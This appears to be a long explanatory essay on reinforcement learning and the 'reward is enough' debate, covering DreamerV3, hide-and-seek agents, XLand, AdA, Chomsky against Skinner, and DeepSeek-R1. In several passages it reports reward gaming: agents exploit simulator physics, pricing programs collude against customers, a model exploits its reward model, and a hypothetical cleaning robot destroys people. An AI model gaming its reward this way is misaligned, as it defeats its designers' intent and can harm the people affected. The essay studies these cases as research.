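Outside board games, a program rarely has exact rules to search with, but it can learn to predict what its actions will do. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, trains a *world model*, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. It then trains its policy and a value function on sequences the world model generates.

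The researchers tested DreamerV3 in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a landscape that is different each time. Getting a diamond takes a long series of tasks, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds without learning from human play. Every agent they trained used a single graphics processor and found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about two months of playing time.

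The program earned one point for each of twelve milestones, the last of which was the diamond. The researchers had thus broken the task into stages, as Skinner would have done, and had made blocks break faster than in the normal game. Their tests showed that the program's world model depended mainly on predicting observations, and much less on predicting rewards. The program then used reward to learn what to do in that world. In 2016 one of the commenters had suggested a similar division, in which a powerful learner builds abstractions without reward and a crude reward learner uses them.

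### The artificial rat

Loosemore's next step up is a rat that can get by in the real world. In 2020, Josh Merel and colleagues built a virtual rodent, a physically realistic simulated rat body, and trained a network to control it using vision and body sense. The network learned four tasks by reward, including jumping over gaps and foraging in a maze.

Diego Aldarondo and colleagues used a virtual rodent differently in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They recorded the movements of real rats and rewarded a neural network for making the simulated body follow them. The training algorithm was reinforcement learning, but the behaviour came from the rats. The network had to discover which forces produce a given movement. Its internal activity predicted the activity in two movement-related areas of the rats' brains better than measurements of the movements themselves did. This result is about how brains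 control bodies, and it doesn't show that reward can teach a network to live like a rat.

Both animals existed only in simulation, but policies trained in simulation have also controlled real four-legged robots. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a policy to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes on one graphics processor, and it worked on a real robot. The following year, Takahiro Miki and colleagues sent a similar robot up a hiking trail in the Alps. They had trained one policy by reward in simulation, with perfect information about the terrain, and a second policy to imitate the first using the robot's imperfect sensors. These robots can run around like a rat, but they don't find their own food or avoid predators.

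### Cooking and housework

Robots have begun to cook and tidy, mostly without learning from reward. In 2024, Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot from Stanford University, fried and served a shrimp after learning from people who had steered its arms through the task. In 2025, Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had learned by imitating human-operated robots and from images and text, again without reward.

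Later that year the company added reward in a model called π\*0.6. The robot started from imitation, then practised jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. People stepped in to correct some mistakes and marked attempts as successes or failures. A value function learned to predict how many steps remained until success, so the company could tell which actions had brought the robot closer. According to Physical Intelligence, this more than doubled the robot's hourly output on some of the hardest tasks.

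In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. Figure says the part of the system that handles balance and coordination learned in simulation by following recorded human movements, as Aldarondo's rodent had followed rats. These are the companies' own demonstrations, and they don't establish how reliable the robots would be in an ordinary home. But they show a fairly consistent method, in which imitation supplies most of the behaviour and reward makes it faster, steadier or less prone to error.

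### The forecast and the argument

Loosemore's forecast about scale was wrong for any system that combines reward with other kinds of learning. No experiment above needed the planet's computing power, let alone a galaxy's. The computing power needed to master Go also fell. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo reached superhuman strength after 19 days of self-play on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

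A learner that had to try each situation separately would face the exponential growth he predicted. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and AlphaGo Zero trained on about 1.4 billion samples in its three-day run. It could play well in positions it had never seen because its network applied what it had learned from similar ones.

The forecast is harder to dismiss if it applies only to learning from reward without demonstrations, a simulator or prediction. None of the kitchen robots learned that way, so we can't tell from them what it would take.

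Loosemore's argument about machinery holds up better than the ladder. Every system here that worked had a lot of machinery around the reward, and in the household robots imitation did most of what he would have expected it to do. But he was wrong to conclude that the reward is therefore irrelevant. How much it contributes depends on the task, and Go is close to the most favourable case. The rules of Go let a program simulate the future perfectly and score any number of games without human help, whereas in a kitchen someone has to check whether the shrimp is cooked.

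## Hide-and-seek: complex behaviour from a win-or-lose signal

The Go programs trained against opponents that improved as they did, but they could only place stones on a board. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI later tried similar training in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. They rewarded one team of agents for staying hidden and the other for finding it. The agents learned to build shelters, break into them and lock away objects that their opponents could climb on, although none of these behaviours was part of the reward function.

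### The rules and the reward

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a new layout of walls and rooms. The agents can move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody receives reward during that period.

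In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite reward. If the hiders stay hidden for a share x of those steps, each hider's undiscounted return is 144(2x − 1), or 72 when x is 75%. The only other reward term is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena. Agents get no reward for moving boxes or climbing ramps.

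This reward is as simple as the result of a Go game, though the agents receive it far more often. They all share one network, which starts untrained, but each agent acts on its own observations and memory. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the network's weights.

### Six strategies

The agents developed six strategies one after another. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number of games for the last one, and Baker and colleagues give the rest.

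| Games played (approximate) | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter and jump in |
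| 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes before building a shelter |

The seekers then learned to use a locked ramp. They brought a box to it, climbed from the ramp onto the box and rode the box across the arena, which the researchers called *box surfing*. The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. Box surfing was possible because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the floor, so an agent that holds the box it is standing on takes the box with it.

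### Why the same reward kept demanding new behaviour

The seekers are part of the hiders' environment. The hiders' expected return therefore depends on both teams' policies, and it can fall even if the hiders' policy stays the same.

Suppose the seekers only know how to chase (the percentages here are invented). Hiders who run away stay hidden 40% of the time, for a return of about −29, and hiders in a shelter stay hidden 90% of the time, for about 115. Locking the ramps too would not raise the return, so training doesn't favour it. Once the seekers learn to use ramps, a shelter alone might keep the hiders hidden only 30% of the time, for a return of about −58. Locking the ramps first would bring the return back to about 115, so it now adds about 173 points, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

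Researchers call this an *autocurriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that competing agents create for one another. An autocurriculum makes the return a poor measure of progress, because two teams that improve equally can keep getting the same return. The hiders' reward was still falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more.

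Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. When novelty depended only on the boxes' positions, a lone agent moved them a great deal. When rotation and speed counted too, it moved them much less, probably because almost any movement then produced something new. Even when the agent did move the boxes, it did so with no obvious purpose, whereas competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to move a box to a particular place.

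### What the arena and the training supplied

The six strategies depended on the setting as well as the reward. The reward stayed the same throughout, but when the researchers removed the walls, the agents developed only four. When they also limited each side to one agent and used a fixed set of boxes in fixed positions, the agents developed two. A more varied arena gave the agents more to learn and seems to have helped them discover what the objects could do.

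The agents also had help working out which actions were good. During training, their value function used information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When it was limited to what the agent could see, training with the same computing power never got past the third strategy. Training on much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth. The simulator also gave the agents the position, speed and size of each object in view, so they didn't have to learn to see.

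In another version, the seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected any. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had not thought of this strategy, which worked very well. Rewarding a result and leaving the method open lets agents find effective strategies the designer missed, but it gives the designer little control over which strategy they use.

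### Learning from flaws in the simulator

A real robot couldn't box-surf, because pulling on a box while standing on it doesn't move the box. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes other tricks from OpenAI's account of the experiment. Hiders removed ramps from the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it forever. OpenAI warns that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

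These cases differ from the boat in the lagoon, which scored points without racing. A seeker on a box really does find the hiders, so the reward matched the game, and the flaw was in the simulator's physics. The policy would still fail in a real room. Competition doesn't remove such flaws, as the hiders responded to box surfing by learning a defence that is only necessary because the simulator allows it.

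### Skills that stayed in the game

Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks in the same kind of world. On three of them, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point, agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than agents that started with random weights. But they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, even though they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. The researchers suspect that the network had stored its skills in a form too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse.

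The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability animals have to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer tests suggest that hide-and-seek mostly fitted its agents to one niche.

### XLand: changing the game itself

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) addressed this by varying the goal as well as the arena. Their paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describes XLand, a simulated world in which a program generates landscapes, objects and games. Each goal combines simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is true. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hider's goal is to stay out of the opponent's sight. The agent receives its goal as an input,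 so a single policy can play many games.

Training on a fixed mix of tasks didn't work. One reason may be that, as with the docking robot, an agent learns nothing from a task it always completes or never completes. Stooke and colleagues' system kept generating new tasks to suit the agents' current ability, and each generation of agents learned partly from the previous generation's policies.

The resulting agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played in training. This is a low standard, since the agent earns some reward even if it meets its goal for only one step. But its skills were more reusable than those of the hide-and-seek agents. Another 100 million steps of training, about half an hour on DeepMind's computers, could greatly improve its performance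 on a new task, whereas agents starting from scratch often failed completely.

### AdA: learning to experiment

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to discover hidden rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The rule may be partly or completely hidden from the agent.

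In training, AdA got up to six attempts at a task. The arena reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory. Suppose the goal requires combining the right pair of objects, there are four possible pairs, and each attempt leaves time to test one. An agent that picks a pair at random each time succeeds in 1.5 of six attempts on average. One that tries a new pair each time until it finds the right one, then keeps using it, succeeds in 4.5 on average. The reward therefore favours policies that learn during the task, without a bonus for curiosity.

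After training, the researchers fixed the network's weights and gave AdA new tasks. AdA could still improve from one attempt to the next because its memory contained what it had tried and what reward had followed. On 30 tasks it hadn't trained on, it adapted about as fast as human players who had practised in XLand. Unlike the basic policy-gradient agent, AdA receives its reward as an input and uses it as evidence about the task.

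AdA is good evidence for what reward can do, because its designers used no human demonstrations in training and no extra rewards for partial progress. The network learned to predict future rewards, values and actions, and its vision developed along with these predictions. The designers did need a curriculum of tasks at the edge of its ability, and a smaller agent, itself trained by reward, to guide it through its first four billion steps. The type of memory was also crucial, since an ordinary recurrent network couldn't adapt in this world. AdA's new tasks used the same kinds of objects and relations as its training tasks, so its success doesn't show that it could adapt to a very different setting, such as a kitchen.

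### What *Reward is enough* claims

*Reward is enough* makes a similar argument about the natural world. The squirrel and kitchen robot in its examples need many abilities to earn one simple reward, just as the hiders had to deal with the ramps because the seekers used them. The paper's most extreme example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company.

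The pebble argument is about the best possible behaviour, which an agent may never learn. The paper separately conjectures that powerful agents will in practice develop such abilities through trial and error, but it gives no guarantee about how much experience they will need. It also accepts that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

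Doina Precup, who co-wrote the paper, gave it the alternative title "Interaction + Goals are enough" in her lecture slides. That title fits the hide-and-seek results well, since the number of strategies depended on what the agents could interact with while their goals stayed the same.

Silver and Sutton made the practical case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems trained on human text will run short of useful new text, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person judging a proposed action in advance. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

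Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that pursues this idea, as Sutton's company Oak Lab does.

### A songbird with two rewards

Steven Byrnes replied to the 2021 paper in an essay titled *Reward Is Not Enough*. He complains that the paper doesn't clearly distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. If the reward is reproductive success over millions of generations, then reward obviously produced perception and language, because evolution did. But Byrnes thinks it is mostly false that an animal's brain learns everything from one reward during its life.

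His main example is a young songbird that has to learn to sing and decide when to practise. Suppose a circuit in its brain rates each song with a number q from 0 to 1, and an hour of foraging is worth 0.5. If practice earns q, a bird whose songs rate 0.1 will forage instead and never improve. If practice earns 1 − q, the bird will practise, but singing better will lower its reward, for example from 0.9 to 0.8 when q rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

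Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either. A bird that improves by 0.001 an hour would receive almost no reward for practising, although a slow learner needs the practice most.

The solution is to train two parts of the brain with different rewards. The part that controls the song receives q, so it learns to sing better. The part that decides how to spend the hour receives 1 − q for practising, so it chooses practice until q reaches 0.5 and then switches to foraging. Byrnes says evolution found essentially this solution, citing research on birds by Fee and Goldberg.

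The songbird could instead receive a single reward, in spring, for attracting a mate. In principle, this reward ranks every way of dividing the winter between singing and foraging, but a bird has few springs in which to learn from it. The difficulty is therefore in learning from a single reward rather than in expressing the goal with one, and a learner with millions of simulated springs might not need the second reward.

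In Byrnes's other example, Ned is camping when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the bad experience changed every connection in his brain that contributed to it, he might become less likely to go camping, but also less likely to open his eyes or recognise a spider. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this kind of wishful thinking by training perception largely on prediction instead of reward.

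AdA shows that a network can learn to see from reward-based training if it gets billions of steps in which mistakes have consequences. An agent that stopped recognising spiders would be bitten more often, and further training would correct it. Ned could not survive many bites, so Byrnes's point is much stronger for animals than for simulated agents.

Byrnes expects defenders to reply that a system with several learning signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. *Reward is enough* does say that an agent may learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to get more reward. So the two sides disagree less about how to build a capable agent than about whether "reward is enough" fairly describes the method. The phrase gives an engineer very little guidance if it allows any number of other training signals.

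### Does the hypothesis revive behaviourism?

Glukhov doesn't accept even the evolutionary version. He sees reproduction as necessary for evolution but not as its goal, and he points out that plants are far more successful than people if success means total biomass.

Glukhov also argues that the hypothesis revives behaviourism, with states and actions in place of stimuli and responses. *Reward is enough* had anticipated this charge, saying that, unlike in behaviourism, a reinforcement-learning agent can build up an internal state and use it. Glukhov replies that even Skinner didn't deny inner states, but thought that a person's genes and history explained more.

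Both theories explain complex behaviour by its consequences, but AdA's designers couldn't treat the agent's internal workings as secondary. With the same rewards and tasks, the agent adapted with one kind of memory but not with another, and no one could have predicted this from the history of rewards alone. The experiments are therefore less behaviourist than the slogan, and they are evidence against taking it literally.

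Glukhov's most practical objection is that the kitchen robot could keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the crockery and the people who use it. A designer can add constraints to prevent this, but then the robot's behaviour depends partly on a person's intelligence, and a new pet or toddler may require new constraints. Glukhov adds that real rewards have several dimensions, as Vamplew and colleagues also argued.

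Silver and Sutton offer a partial answer in their 2025 essay. They suggest that a network could calculate the reward from many measurements, and that feedback from dissatisfied users could adjust the network. The agent would still maximise one number, but people would keep correcting what the number measures. Silver and Sutton thereby concede much of Glukhov's point, and their approach works only if users complain before serious harm occurs.

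He also seems to overstate his case when he says that optimising a reward can't produce inventions such as block codes, which protect data by adding a short summary to each block. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices and lost a point for every step. It found a new method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices in 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. People had first turned the problem into a game, which was a substantial part of the achievement.

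### Dealing with the same partner again

Glukhov also argues that reward can't explain why people keep rules, because they often gain by breaking them. They do often gain in a single encounter, but not necessarily when the same people meet again.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

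Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both players cooperate until one defects, and from then on the other always defects. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 at once, but only 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

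If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Two players who care only about their own reward can therefore have good reason to keep a rule. But two players who always defect have no reason to change, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. The reward allows both outcomes, so which one the agents learn depends on how they train.

Untrained agents tend to learn the wrong strategy, which is to defect. At first, their choices hardly depend on what the other player did. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q regardless of the past, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q more. Training therefore pushes both agents towards defecting before either has learned to retaliate.

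With δ at 0.9, cooperating but retaliating against defection is a better policy than always defecting if more than one opponent in 17 also retaliates and the rest always defect. A player who retaliates gets 30 against another who does the same and 9 against one who always defects. A player who always defects gets 14 against one who retaliates and 10 against another who always defects.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player received a reward of −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Ordinary policy-gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Learners that accounted for how their own actions would change the opponent's learning averaged −1.06, and mostly repeated whatever the opponent had done in the previous round.

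Simple programs sometimes learn to retaliate too. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated pricing programs that learned from profit alone. Without being told to collude, the programs kept prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. This cooperation came at customers' expense, so it isn't evidence that repeated dealings teach agents to behave well.

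In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues at Google reported that agents with memory learned to cooperate when they trained against a varied mix of opponents. The agents had no built-in assumptions about how those opponents learn. As in XLand, variety in training seems to have produced behaviour that the reward alone didn't.

### When a simple reward is enough in practice

The case for simple rewards is strongest when practice is fast and inexpensive. One of OpenAI's training runs reached the fourth hide-and-seek strategy after 132 million simulated games in 34 hours, more than a thousand games per second. At one game a minute, a single physical arena would need about 250 years to run that many. Using many arenas would take less time but add the expense of buying and repairing equipment.

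The agent also needs an outcome measure that it can't game. A simulator can calculate exactly whether a seeker has a clear view of a hider, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. "Clean" is harder to define, as Glukhov's robot shows. Even an exact measure can reward unintended behaviour if the simulated physics is wrong, which is how box surfing earned its reward.

Finally, the opponents or tasks have to keep getting harder, not just change. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to one that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock. Each change beats the current opponent, but after three changes the agents are back where they started. Hide-and-seek went further because a defence against ramps remained useful after the seekers began to surf. But Baker and colleagues doubt that their arena allows a seventh strategy, so getting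 new strategies from the same reward would require a richer arena.

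## Language models: what reward adds after learning from text

The hide-and-seek agents began with random weights, so they had to learn everything through play. A language model can already write fluent text before it receives any reward, because it has learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. Psychologists and linguists argued about reward and language long before such models existed, and the models don't fit either side's account neatly.

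### Chomsky against Skinner

In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which explains speech in the terms he had used for rats and pigeons. He held that a speaker's present surroundings and history of reinforcement account for nearly everything the speaker says.

Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, replied that these terms have a clear meaning only in the laboratory. Someone who looks at a painting may say "Dutch", and Skinner would attribute this to subtle properties of the picture. But the same person might instead say that the painting clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low. Skinner could identify which property was the stimulus only after hearing the remark, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

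Chomsky thought Skinner used "reinforcement" even more loosely, as a substitute for "wants" or "likes". In Skinner's book, an artist is reinforced by the effect of a work on other people, and a child by hearing itself imitate an aeroplane. Skinner's account of threats also seemed to imply that people would respond properly to "Your money or your life" only if they had been killed before.

This objection doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the designer writes down the reward before training starts. Anyone can check whether an answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 without waiting to see what the learner does next.

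Chomsky's evidence about learning is more relevant to machines. Rats that had explored a maze without reward made far fewer errors, once food was placed in it, than rats that had never explored it. Young children of immigrants pick up a language from other children in the street, often better than their parents ever do. Adults who read a newspaper understand sentences unlike any they have seen before. Chomsky found no support for the idea that parents must shape a child's speech by careful reward. He listed reinforcement among the important factors in learning language, along with observation, curiosity, imitation and a capacity to generalise that might be largely innate, but said that no evidence settled how much each contributes.

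The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale (1970), in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, answered that Skinner had offered a hypothesis based on well-tested principles, and that pointing out it was still untested for speech did not refute it. He also complained that Chomsky had attacked theories Skinner didn't hold. The complaint has some merit, since Chomsky spends several paragraphs on the theory that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger, and only briefly mentions that Skinner rejects it. Skinner never wrote a reply, and in a lecture reprinted with the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior* he admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility. Textbooks often present Chomsky as the winner, according to a later article, *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* The article takes conditioning more seriously but grants that Skinner overstated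 his case.

### Language from prediction

In pretraining, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text. After "The boy stood on the burning", the text supplies the next word, "deck", whereas a reward would only indicate how good the model's own guess was.

Language models learned grammar by predicting text, without anyone reinforcing what they wrote, so their success does not support Skinner's account of language learning. Calling a correct prediction "rewarding" would be the loose use of the word that Chomsky criticised.

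It is less clear whether the models also count against Chomsky. In the 1960s he developed the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, that children hear too little to work out the right grammatical rules unless something innate guides them. For example, English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child might instead guess a simpler rule, moving the first "is" to the front, which would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that show the simpler rule is wrong, yet they don't seem to make this mistake.

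Modern models pass many tests of such rules, and in 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models refute Chomsky's approach to language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) raises the possibility that they succeed only by using far more data than any child gets. It puts the relevant range for children at 10 to 50 million words. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times the upper figure. A fair test would be to train a model on as much text as a child gets, with the sentences that reveal the rule removed.

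Another part of the dispute is about languages that no human community could speak. Chomsky has said that language models learn these as easily as real ones. To test this, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on distorted versions of English in 2024. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that the models did worse the more impossible the language was.

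One explanation is that the mathematical structure of these networks favours some patterns over others, which helps them acquire language. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) cites the linguist Marco Baroni for this argument. If he is right, the models support Chomsky's general point that the learner contributes something, but not his more specific claim that people inherit a grammar.

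### Rewarding only the right answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tested what reward can add to a pretrained model. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. It instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags. The program checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked code by running it on test cases.

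For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two right and six wrong, and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer then scores 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores.

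Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If one of the eight answers is right, it scores +2.65. If seven are right, each scores only +0.38, and the wrong answer scores −2.65. If all eight get the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, as in the LoRA experiments. DeepSeek used groups of 16.

The group's average replaces the value function used in other programs. DeepSeek therefore didn't need to train a second network, which would have been about as large as the language model.

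On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Both of the higher scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level science questions.

The model's solutions grew longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It increasingly checked its work, went back to earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages. DeepSeek hadn't rewarded checking itself, but solutions that included it presumably reached the right answer more often. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to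 about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

The training had less effect on tasks that it didn't reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution.

### Whether reward creates ability or selects it

DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit. The company says the pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The pretrained model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones. At the rates given earlier, about three bits per token of text and one bit per rewarded attempt, pretraining supplied about eight million times as much information as the reward did.

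Yang Yue and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their pretrained counterparts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each model had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had dozens or hundreds. On this evidence, reward made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems that the model could solve at all. For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. It would solve about 1% of the problems with one attempt at each, but about 92% with 256. A reward-trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60% however many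 attempts it gets.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to hard problems and usually found at least one with sound reasoning. A guessed program is also very unlikely to pass its tests.

In the same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers.

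Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to a limit in the algorithm, which stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion, such as 20%. Without this limit, random rewards should cancel out on average. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can reach the lower one. The limit therefore restrains decreases more than increases for likely tokens, which become even more likely. This model often reasoned by writing code, and its answers tended to be better when it did, so strengthening that habit through training improved its results. Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits, gained little or nothing.

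The test may also have been flawed. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each problem from the same set, and it completed more than half of them word for word, so it had probably seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The random-reward result is therefore good evidence that a higher score needn't mean the reward taught anything, but it is much weaker evidence about what correct rewards can do.

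Studies of longer and more varied training found a larger role for reward. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, so tests on familiar mathematics may have missed most of the effect. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences than any it had trained on. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

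*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which the researchers used artificial problems and controlled the pretraining. Training with reward increased the number of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the rewarded problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Reward could extend the model's skills to another setting only if the model had a little experience of that setting from pretraining.

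The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the pretrained model takes each correct step with probability 0.1. It solves the problem once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If reward on shorter problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model solves the long problem about 35% of the time. The complete solution is new for practical purposes, even though the pretrained model could already take each step, just as a dog could already turn its head and walk before Skinner's trainer taught it to touch a cupboard handle.

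By 2026, the argument was largely about the conditions under which reward adds something, and some researchers were trying to create those conditions. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) broke hard problems into sub-questions whose answers a program could check. If fewer than half of the model's eight attempts at a problem succeeded, it tried again with the sub-questions and earned credit for each correct answer if all the earlier ones were also correct. This raised average accuracy on four tests to 65.9%, from 55.8% with a reward for the final answer alone. When Liu and colleagues allowed 128 attempts, they found no sign that the sub-questions had limited what the model could solve. However, someone had to prepare the sub-questions in advance, and they contain knowledge of how to approach the problem that the original reward did not.

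### When no program can check the answer

A program can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. DeepSeek added several other kinds of training for its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, starting with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The model became much better at following instructions, but its AIME score at this stage was 59.0%, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Further training that rewarded correct answers closed most of that gap.

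DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of words in the right language, which made its reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate. To reward general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, picked the better reply in each pair. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

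Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model apply it. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which uses a short list of written principles as its constitution. A model first used these principles to criticise and revise its own replies, and was trained on the revisions. It then compared pairs of replies and picked the one that better followed a principle. A reward model was trained on those choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. People still compared replies for helpfulness, but the model made the comparisons for harmlessness.

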